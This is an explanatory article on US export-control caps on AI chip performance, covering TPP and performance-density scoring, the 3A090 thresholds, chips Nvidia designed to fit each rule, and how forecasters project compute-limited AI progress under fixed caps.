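# Caps on AI chip performance and forecasts of compute-limited progress

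## What a cap on chip performance limits

A cap on AI chip performance is a legal limit above which a company needs a licence to sell a processor to certain foreign buyers, and the government may well refuse that licence. The United States sets most of these caps. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022, much as earlier rules had restricted supercomputers in the 1990s. It revised the limits in October 2023 and again in January 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the aim is to withhold the chips that train large AI systems, and so limit China's ability to use those systems to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons.

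Forecasters also use the caps to predict how quickly a country's AI models will improve. They assume that developers who cannot buy chips above a certain speed will have less computing power ("compute"), and that their models will therefore improve more slowly. Either assumption can be wrong, because a cap limits the speed of a single chip, whereas the forecast is about what many thousands of chips accomplish together over several years.

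### Chips, memory and clusters

A die is a single piece of silicon, cut from a wafer, that carries circuits for computing or storing data. The manufacturer mounts one or more dies in a housing, called a package, to make a part it can sell, and "chip" usually means the finished package. AI chips for data centres usually have memory inside the package too. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe the standard layout as a large processor die connected to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each containing up to 16 memory dies. Nvidia's H100 has five such stacks and the later B100 has eight. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from and write to its memory, and is separate from the speed of its arithmetic.

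A die and the package that contains it can perform differently. CSET points out that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a single die may be faster than the finished product. But a package with several dies outperforms any one of them.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that leading models far exceed the memory of any single device. Developers therefore split a model across a cluster, which is a set of chips linked by a network so that they can work on one job. The chips must exchange data as they work, and the rate of that exchange is called interconnect bandwidth.

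Chip performance is measured in operations per second, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication, while the compute used to make a model is measured in total operations. A chip that performs 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second, roughly the class of an H100, would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 operations. A cluster of 1,000 such chips would take about 116 days if every chip ran at full speed throughout, which doesn't happen in real clusters. Slower chips can therefore perform the same total number of operations as faster ones, given enough time or enough chips.

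### Training and inference

Training produces a model. The cluster processes a vast amount of text or other data for weeks and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, and it has two phases with different demands on the hardware.

In prefill, the model reads the prompt. It processes all the tokens (words or fragments of words) at the same time, much as it does in training, and the chip's arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each step fetches a lot of data from memory but does little arithmetic with it, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Engineers call this work memory-bound, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would hardly finish it sooner. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes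 that sustained memory bandwidth, not peak arithmetic speed, determines how many tokens per second a system can deliver during decode.

This division is a rule of thumb, and the bottlenecks can shift. In simulations from *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, very short and very long prompts both push prefill towards the memory limit, and decode becomes more sensitive to arithmetic speed when the system handles a large batch of requests.

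Training and inference also place different demands on the network. Ma and Patterson write that before large language models, inference usually ran on one chip, while training needed a supercomputer designed to move large volumes of data. Inference on a large model now also needs many chips, but during decode they send one another small, frequent messages, so the delay on each message matters more than the volume of data.

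A cap only on operations per second therefore slows training and prefill more reliably than it slows decode. A buyer could have ample hardware to serve a model to users but not enough to train the next one.

### Four kinds of limit

Public discussion tends to conflate limits on the performance of one chip, the number of chips, the compute in one facility, and the operations in one training run.

The chip-level limit is the oldest part of the AI controls. BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) makes a chip eligible for case-by-case review when an American exporter wants to ship it to China or Macau, provided its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500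 gigabytes per second. A chip above either figure faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia's H200 is below both, but the exporter still needs a licence and has to meet a list of conditions, so a sale is not guaranteed.

One of those conditions limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers have taken 400,000 units, the ceiling is 200,000, and it rises with further American sales. BIS had earlier tried to limit quantity more directly through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule set BIS allocations of total TPP for each country, and approved buyers in the middle tier of countries could purchase the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip) over two years, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence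 Diffusion* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026.

The same November rule also set a limit per facility. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the covered chips. TechCrunch estimated that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the count includes linked sites that share resources, balance workloads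 or replicate data as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit just by dividing the chips between buildings. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries.

Thresholds on a training run measure the total number of operations, regardless of how fast the hardware performs them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties on cloud providers with clusters above 10^20 operations per second and a certain network speed. Neither the Act's threshold nor the order's prohibits training, so forecasters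 who treat such thresholds as ceilings will expect a slowdown that the law does not require.

The American facility limit of 12,000,000 TPP is a rate, while the European figure of 10^25 operations is a total amount. At 16-bit precision, the American limit equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A company that rented just under that much compute could carry out 10^25 operations in about five months at full speed. The facility limit would therefore delay a model that required 10^25 operations, but would not rule it out.

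All these caps are static, meaning the seller or regulator sets them before the chip is used. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani, Malek and colleagues (2026) propose circuits that would instead slow a normally unrestricted chip while it runs. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%.

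### From the cap to a forecast

To predict AI capability from a chip cap, a forecaster first has to work out the best chip the cap permits. The next step is to estimate installed compute, which is the combined performance of all the AI chips a company or country can use at a given time. The forecaster then has to estimate how much of that compute goes into research and training, and what capability results.

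A cap limits a buyer only if it makes the best chip they can obtain meaningfully worse. The 2022 cap did this less than BIS intended. Nvidia legally designed chips for the Chinese market that fell below the thresholds, and CSET reports that BIS came to believe these could be nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted chips. A forecaster also has to consider what the buyer can get elsewhere, since a domestic manufacturer may offer a better chip than any that American law allows to be exported.

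A cap on chip performance doesn't limit installed compute if the buyer can make up for the lost speed with more chips. Suppose a cap makes each chip four times slower. A job that took 1,000 chips 116 days now takes the same number of chips 463 days. But if the buyer can get 4,000 of the slower chips, find the electricity for them and link them well enough to work as one cluster, the job takes 116 days again, and the cap has only changed what it costs. Each of those conditions can fail. For instance, four slow chips may well draw more power than one fast one, and a larger cluster has more data to pass between chips. CSET suggests that officials tightened the rules in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from training large models on greater numbers of slower chips.

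A country can also use chips it did not buy under the current cap. In 2023, CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on stockpiles of earlier imports and noted that they could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers abroad. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that export controls assumed both renting and aggregation would be prevented, but did not themselves prevent either. The November rule addresses renting above its threshold but does not address chips already in the country.

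Installed compute does not translate directly into better models, because developers also need chips to serve their customers. A developer short of compute can serve fewer users to protect its research, or it can lose research time to a popular product. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, exclude the compute used to serve customers (inference) and divide the rest into training compute, which is used to train the models, and experimental compute, which researchers use to find better algorithms. Their main result assumes that each remains a fixed share of the total. If a cap led a developer to change the mix, that assumption would fail, though the direction of the change is hard to predict.

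The remaining step is from research and training compute to capability. Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. That result depends on progress being compute-limited.

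Compute-limited progress is growth in capability whose pace depends on the available compute rather than on researchers, data or ideas. A practical test is to imagine a developer with twice the chips and the same staff and data. If its models would improve markedly faster, compute is the limit. If the extra chips would sit idle because the developer lacked good experiments to run or good data to train on, the limit is something else, and a chip cap could take away much of the hardware before progress slowed.

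Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. They argue that this is plausible and that it simplifies the relation between compute and time horizon. They acknowledge that it also excludes a software-only singularity, a runaway process in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input, and the original result holds as long as the research workforce and compute grow at similar rates. An export cap could break that condition because it restricts chips but not hiring. If the workforce kept growing while compute growth halved, the extended model would predict a slowdown of less than half.

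The amount of compute that a given capability requires can change. Progress in hardware and software lowers the cost of reaching that capability, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that this will erode many compute-based controls over time. A developer under a cap can therefore keep improving with the same amount of compute, and the forecaster has to estimate how much of that improvement would have needed more chips to discover.

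## How export rules measure a chip

Forecasters need to know how export rules score chips to work out the best chip a cap permits. The American limits, in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List of goods that may need an export licence, use two numbers. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and performance density divides TPP by the area of the silicon that does it. A chip designer can calculate both long before selling anything, which makes the rule easy to apply but also easy to design around. Nvidia has made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, each within the limits in force at the time.

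### Total processing performance

The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole of entry 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist mostly of this step. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can usually process more of them per second.

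If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds their TPP scores together. If it can work at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates TPP at each one and uses the highest. In the regulation's example, a chip reaches a score of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers or 300 trillion on 16-bit floating-point numbers.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 shows how to apply the formula, and how to get it wrong. For the fastest version, it lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity. Sparsity is a shortcut for matrices in which half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern. The chip skips the zeros and so appears to work twice as fast. BIS does not count this gain. TPP uses the dense figure, for matrices with no zeros to skip, which is half of 3,958, or 1,979. Data sheets already count each multiply-accumulate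 as two operations, so the only step left is to multiply by 8 bits:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure gives practically the same result, since the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

Some press reports give the H100 about half this score, probably because the data sheet also lists 1,979 as the 16-bit speed with sparsity. Someone who assumes that 1,979 always includes sparsity will halve it again, multiply by 8 and get 7,916. The TechCrunch estimate reported by The Vanguard USA supports the higher score. It equates 12,000,000 TPP with about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 each. At 7,916 each, the same limit would allow more than 1,500 H100s.

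### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die (one that computes rather than stores data) made using a process with non-planar transistors, which have a raised, three-dimensional structure. According to CSET, these transistors typically come with manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres or below. A BIS official clarified in November 2023 that the area includes the whole logic die, with its caches (small, fast memories on the processor itself), but not separate stacks of HBM.

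The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The A100, one generation older, has a slightly larger die and less than a third of the TPP, so its density is about 6.

CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Better designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations into the same area and usually use less energy per operation. But a manufacturer can switch off part of a die before selling it, which reduces its TPP without changing its area. The chip's density then falls, even though its transistors are just as advanced.

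### The thresholds in entry 3A090

The entry sorts chips into two main groups, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a group if it meets either of that group's two tests.

| Test | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more and less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more and less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more and less than 5.92 |

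These tests apply in full to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Other chips, such as gaming chips, are outside both groups unless their TPP is at least 4,800. CSET says lawyers and officials classify a chip by its features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and by the company's press releases and data sheets.

The group determines how hard the chip is to export. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip in 3A090.a needed a full licence for China, which BIS would deny in most cases. A data-centre chip in 3A090.b qualified for a lighter procedure called Notified Advanced Computing, which required the exporter to apply at least 25 days before shipping the chip to China. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more also qualified, and CSET gives the Nvidia RTX 4090 as an example.

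A data-centre chip therefore avoids the entry if its TPP is below 1,600, whatever its density. It also avoids the entry if its TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, or if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is below 1.6. To stay below a density of 1.6, a chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of logic, more than three and a half times the area of an H100 die, so the density test matters most for chips that join several dies.

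The table below applies the tests to seven data-centre chips. The speeds are the manufacturers' figures, without sparsity, at the bit length that gives the highest score. The die areas of AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's B300 are estimates, but both chips score far above 4,800, so their density doesn't affect the result.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Density | Group |
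|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 242 | 8 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | neither |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,919 | about 2,400 | about 9 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | about 1,600 | about 38 | 3A090.a |

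The L4, a small card used mainly for inference and video, has the lowest TPP in the table, but it falls in the stricter group because its TPP is high for the size of its die. The H20 has a higher TPP and much faster memory, yet it is in neither group.

The H20 narrowly avoids 3A090.b. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the first test's threshold of 2,400. The second test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 exceeds that TPP, but its density is 2.9. At the same TPP, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have reached the density threshold and been controlled. Nvidia avoided this by using the H100's large die with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. The H20 therefore uses as much logic silicon as an H100 but has 15% of its TPP.

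### Chips made to fit each rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) covered a chip only if it had both a score of at least 4,800 and a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips. The transfer rate was the total in both directions over all the chip's connections, except those to volatile memory. The A100 only just met both thresholds. It scores 4,992, and its NVLink connection, which Nvidia uses to join its chips to one another, runs at 600 gigabytes per second.

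A chip fell outside this rule if it missed just one of the conditions, and Nvidia chose the transfer rate. It made the A800 by cutting the A100's NVLink rate to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 by cutting the H100's from 900 to 400. Both chips' total transfer rates stayed below 600, even counting the ordinary connection to the server. The cut had to be permanent because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate.

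Neither product lost any TPP. It was legal to export the H800, with a TPP of 15,832, to China, but not the A100, which had less than a third of that. Slower links hamper training, but engineers can reduce how much data the chips exchange, and BIS came to see chips with slower links as nearly as useful for training as the restricted ones.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old paragraph with the simpler 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which had no test of transfer rate, so the limit of 4,800 now covered both the A800 and the H800. CSET suggests that officials also wanted a limit of 1,600, to catch weaker chips that buyers could use in bulk. But a limit of 1,600 on its own would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to control.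 The density test and the data-centre test let BIS lower the limit for modern data-centre chips only.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the calculation at the same time. The 2022 version had separate counts for ordinary processors, specialised computing units and analogue circuits. One of its formulas counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit with N inputs updated its output. The 2022 version also took the bit length from the longest input or output of an operation. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so on a literal reading their scores would have doubled, though BIS's worked example ignored this. The current definition takes the bit length only from the numbers that the chip multiplies. BIS said it made the change to simplify the calculations, after a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the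 rule.

Nvidia responded with the H20. Because the new rule didn't limit transfer rate, Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100, but cut its arithmetic performance, the only thing the new rule measured. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to get a licence for the H20 anyway. The government gave that order in a notice to the company and did not change the published TPP or density thresholds.

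In January 2026 the government reversed the sequence and set limits to fit chips it had already chosen. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump had announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS then set the limits for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second so that both chips would qualify. The MI325X is just under the first limit, with a TPP of 20,919, and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000. The H200 is further below both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800. The B300 exceeds both by a wide margin.

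BIS did not change the groups in 3A090, and the new limits affect only how officials treat a licence application. They apply to shipments from the United States, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. In its summary of the rule, BIS restricts the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. An exporter must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. If BIS enforces these conditions, a company can't create a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and expect the same treatment. The 2022 and 2023 thresholds lacked this safeguard.

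The Bureau of Industry and Security set the November limit on data centres in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the rule's main changes, and none is a new TPP or density threshold for individual chips.

### Peak speed and delivered speed

TPP is based on a chip's peak speed, which the chip reaches only when all its arithmetic units are busy. In practice, the units spend a lot of time waiting for data. Meta reported that its H100s ran at 38% to 43% of their peak 16-bit speed while training the largest of its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024. At 40%, an H100 performs about 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with a peak of about 990 trillion.

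Comparing chips by peak performance can mislead because some lose a larger share of their peak than others. A chip with plenty of memory bandwidth for its arithmetic, such as the H20, will usually spend less time waiting for data. As an illustration, suppose the H20 ran at 70% of its peak on a job where the H100 reached 40%. The H20 would deliver about 104 trillion 16-bit operations per second and the H100 about 396 trillion. The H20 would then be about 26% as fast, while TPP suggests 15%. When generating text, which is limited by memory bandwidth, the gap between the two chips could disappear altogether.

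TPP also doesn't reflect some changes that make a chip slower. Ma, Forzani, Malek and colleagues propose throttling circuits for the A100's memory. An A100 slowed by these circuits would still score 4,992 and need the same licence, because its arithmetic units would be unchanged.

Regulators still have good reasons to use the peak. Delivered speed depends on the model, the software and the rest of the cluster, so better software could push a chip over a limit on delivered speed after the sale. A company could also tune its chip to do badly on whatever test the government chose. TPP depends only on the chip's design, and exporters can take it from a data sheet. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent American laboratory has to confirm it before each shipment leaves the country, usually by testing a sample. The lab also confirms the memory bandwidth, the interconnect bandwidth and the amount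 of memory in the package. Of these three, only memory bandwidth has a limit, so BIS now collects the other two without using them to decide which chips qualify.

### The effect of 4-bit arithmetic

Multiplying by bit length is meant to put chips that work at different precisions on the same scale. This works for most of the chips in the table, because they process twice as many numbers when the numbers are half as long, so their scores stay the same.

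The B300 breaks this pattern because Nvidia gave it extra capacity for 4-bit numbers, which are mostly useful for inference. It performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Its TPP is therefore 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits, and the rule uses the higher figure. That makes the B300's TPP 3.8 times that of an H100, although its peak speed for training at 8 bits is only 2.5 times as high.

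TPP can also understate what a buyer gains. Suppose Nvidia added 4-bit circuits to the H20 that ran at twice its 8-bit speed. Its TPP would still be 592 × 4, or 2,368, and the chip would remain outside 3A090. Yet a company that could run its model in 4-bit numbers without losing much quality would have twice the arithmetic available. TPP doesn't reflect this gain because it treats two 4-bit operations as equal to one 8-bit operation, even though a 4-bit operation is just as useful as an 8-bit one for some jobs.

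TPP is the right number for deciding whether a chip is legal to sell, but it is a poor substitute for a count of useful operations. A forecaster comparing chips should therefore use their speed at the precision developers actually use.

### When the manufacturer cannot calculate the score

The rule works only if someone knows a chip's TPP, and the factory that makes the chip often doesn't. Many chip companies send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms. CSET notes that foundries lack the technology to screen design files for TPP and density, so they mostly rely on what customers tell them. Customers who want to evade the rules have a reason to misreport these figures.

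The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore added a cruder measure that a foundry can check, the number of transistors. In 2023, it told foundries to investigate when a customer's product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. Under stricter rules issued in 2025, a foundry or packaging company exporting an advanced logic chip must presume that it is a data-centre chip in 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise. It can do this with a statement of the chip's TPP and density from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. Alternatively, the foundry or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, this limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

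The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. If the estimate is too close to the limit, the foundry can count the transistors in the design file instead.

A chip's transistor count is only loosely related to its TPP, because transistors can be used for caches, video or networking as well as arithmetic. The L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors and no HBM, so a foundry that counted transistors from the design file could clear a similar chip under the 2029 limit, even though the L4's TPP and density put it in 3A090.a. BIS evidently also found the presumption too easy to escape in other ways. Its November 2026 rule left fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a chip's designer is in a country where advanced chips need a licence.

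### Whether a threshold can hold

Researchers disagree about whether any technical threshold can stay effective as companies adapt to it. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie compare chip controls to whack-a-mole because each time the government bans one chip, the industry comes up with another that the ban doesn't cover. On this view, a more careful definition would only lead the industry to make a different chip. They also argue that better software lets Chinese developers do more with permitted hardware, and they cite a large model that Tencent built with H20 chips.

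A 2025 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposal for secure components that would enforce rules from inside an AI chip, argues that this was true of the 2022 rule but not of its successor. According to the report, the 2023 definition covered the relevant chips, and buyers had to turn to smuggling and other illegal diversion because legally redesigned chips no longer met their needs. If that is correct, the problem is enforcement rather than the definition.

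The H20 is evidence for both positions. Nvidia designed another chip to fit the rule, and it came within 1.3% of a threshold, as the whack-a-mole comparison implies. But the H20 lost far more performance than the previous redesign, the H800. The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed and lost a little over half of its link speed, while the H20 kept the link speed and lost 85% of the arithmetic speed. Losing arithmetic speed is much worse for a company that wants to train a large model, because training depends on it more than other work does.

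The disagreement is therefore largely about which chips are relevant. If the purpose is to limit training, the 2023 thresholds did most of what BIS wanted from a definition. If it is to limit the use of AI in general, including inference, they left out memory bandwidth, the property that matters most for generating text. A rule that measures only arithmetic performance encourages companies to sell chips that are strong in everything else. BIS could cap each additional property as companies exploit it, and in January 2026 it did include memory. But every new test makes the rule more complicated, which was one of the main complaints about the 2022 version.

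BIS's recent rules give some support to the claim about diversion. In November 2026, it extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it described as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for an H100 if a legal chip served them equally well. This evidence is indirect, though, because a country can pose a risk without many chips passing through it, and some buyers may want H100s for work that the H20 could do at a higher cost.

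Lower thresholds would leave less room for redesign, but they also have drawbacks. A member of Congress relayed to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a constituent's warning that the 2022 rule was too broad and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. This objection becomes stronger as a threshold covers more ordinary chips.

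Delay is a problem even for a well-drawn threshold. A year passed between the 2022 rule and the one that covered the A800 and H800, and the later rule did not remove the chips that Chinese companies had bought in the meantime. When commenters asked for more time to prepare for new controls, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. Buyers can likewise stockpile any chip that remains legal while officials work on the next revision.

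The government can raise a threshold as well as lower it. The TPP limit for case-by-case review is now 21,000, almost nine times the 2,400 that the H20 was designed to stay under. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. The government made this change because of a decision about how much performance China should be able to buy, not because of a loophole, so a better definition of TPP would not have prevented it.

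Legal redesign is easier to forecast than diversion. Anyone who read the October 2023 thresholds could have worked out that the best unlicensed chip built from a single large die would have a TPP just below 2,400, and Nvidia's had a TPP of 2,368. Forecasters can't work out the number of diverted chips from the rules, so they have to estimate it from seizures, shipping records and guesswork.

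## What happens to a fixed threshold as chips improve

A fixed threshold stays the same until officials change it, while chips get faster every year. The effect on a buyer under the cap depends on who makes the faster chips. If only companies that obey the cap make them, the buyer is limited to the best permitted chip and falls further behind each year. But if consumer products or foreign chips overtake the threshold, the buyer can use those instead, and the cap no longer restricts anyone.

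One ratio captures both effects:

gap = performance of the best chip anywhere ÷ performance of the best chip the buyer can get

A fixed cap limits the performance available to restricted buyers only as long as nobody outside the rule sells them anything better. When the United States capped the performance of exported supercomputers in the 1990s, the performance those buyers could get rose so quickly that officials had to keep raising the cap.

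### How fast the gap could widen

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT fitted an exponential curve to each specification of 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. Dense 16-bit performance grew by 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. When they looked only at the best chip of each year, it doubled every 1.32 years. Memory bandwidth doubled much more slowly, every 3.41 years across all the chips.

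The paper then compares the chips by TPP, the measure used in the American export rules. Under the rules as of January 2025, the best Nvidia chip that China could buy was the H20, and the best chip in the United States, the B300, had 23.6 times its TPP. Once the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, that ratio fell to 3.54. The ratio is also 3.54 under the original 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200.

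These gaps describe a single moment. To project them, suppose that the cap stays fixed and Nvidia's best chip follows the 1.43-year trend. After t years, the best chip has doubled in performance t/1.43 times, while the permitted chip has not changed, so:

gap(t) = gap(0) × 2^(t/1.43)

Over three years the multiplier is 2^(3/1.43), or about 4.3, so a gap of 3.54 would grow to about 15 and a gap of 23.6 to about 101. Allowing the H200 would offset about 3.9 years of Nvidia's progress, the time the gap would take to widen from 3.54 back to 23.6. These projections are calculated from the study's figures and do not appear in the study itself.

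The starting gap depends heavily on how the B300 is scored, because its extra capacity for 4-bit numbers raises its TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300 at 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 bits. The H20 and H200 get their highest scores at 8 bits, so the study's gaps compare the B300's 4-bit TPP with the other chips' 8-bit TPP. If all three chips are scored at 8 bits, the gaps shrink by more than a third.

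The study's data on exportable chips also cover only Nvidia, although AMD's MI325X qualifies for the same licence review as the H200 and has a higher TPP. The table shows how much each choice matters. All its figures are arithmetic except the 23.6 and 3.54 in the third column.

| Best permitted chip | Bit length used for the B300 | Gap in 2025 | Gap after three years on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
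| Nvidia H20 | 4 | 23.6 | 101 |
| Nvidia H20 | 8 | 15.2 | 65 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4 | 3.54 | 15.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 8 | 2.27 | 9.7 |
| AMD MI325X | 4 | 2.68 | 11.5 |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | 1.72 | 7.4 |

The B300 speeds in the previous section's table are slightly higher than the study's and would raise these gaps by 7% to 11%.

The 8-bit rows are the better starting point for a forecast about training. They are also more consistent with the trend, because the researchers measured it at 16 bits and a chip usually has the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8. Projecting from the 4-bit gap assumes that Nvidia's future chips will keep the B300's unusual advantage at 4 bits.

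The growth rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found that 16-bit performance grew by only 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT attribute the difference from their own rate to two choices. Epoch AI included a wider range of devices, 170 in all, many of them seldom used for AI. It also separated ordinary circuits from Tensor Cores, units that Nvidia added in 2017 to multiply matrices, while the MIT researchers put both in one series because they compete for space on the same die. Over three years, the H200's 8-bit gap of 2.27 would grow to 5.7 at Epoch AI's rate, 9.7 at the MIT rate for all chips and 11 at the MIT rate for each year's best chip.

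The MIT series is reasonable for measuring what a buyer could get in the past, but it includes improvements that Nvidia can't repeat. Circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, which arrived in 2016, and then Tensor Cores raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Nvidia has since made its dies about as large as manufacturing equipment allows and begun joining several in one package. The researchers doubt that the trend will continue at the same rate, because many of the gains came from short-term solutions that may yield diminishing returns. The figure of 1.43 years is therefore better treated as the fast end of a range, at least for projections of more than a few years.

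The gap would also widen more slowly for work that depends on memory bandwidth. If bandwidth keeps doubling every 3.41 years, the gap in bandwidth would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three years, compared with 4.3 for arithmetic.

### How ordinary computers overtook an earlier cap

The projections assume that the threshold stays fixed and that nobody else sells a better chip. Both assumptions failed for supercomputers. From 1991, the Commerce Department used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide which computers needed an export licence. Like TPP, MTOPS was a peak score that a manufacturer could calculate from a design. The formula gave operations on shorter numbers less weight, but reduced it by much less than TPP does. It multiplied the rate of operations by 1/3 + (bit length)/96, so a 64-bit operation counted in full and an 8-bit operation counted for five-twelfths.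 If a computer had several processors, the formula added their scores at a discount.

In January 1996, the government raised the limits. Sellers could now export computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. If the buyer might use the machine for military purposes, they needed a licence starting at 2,000 MTOPS. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

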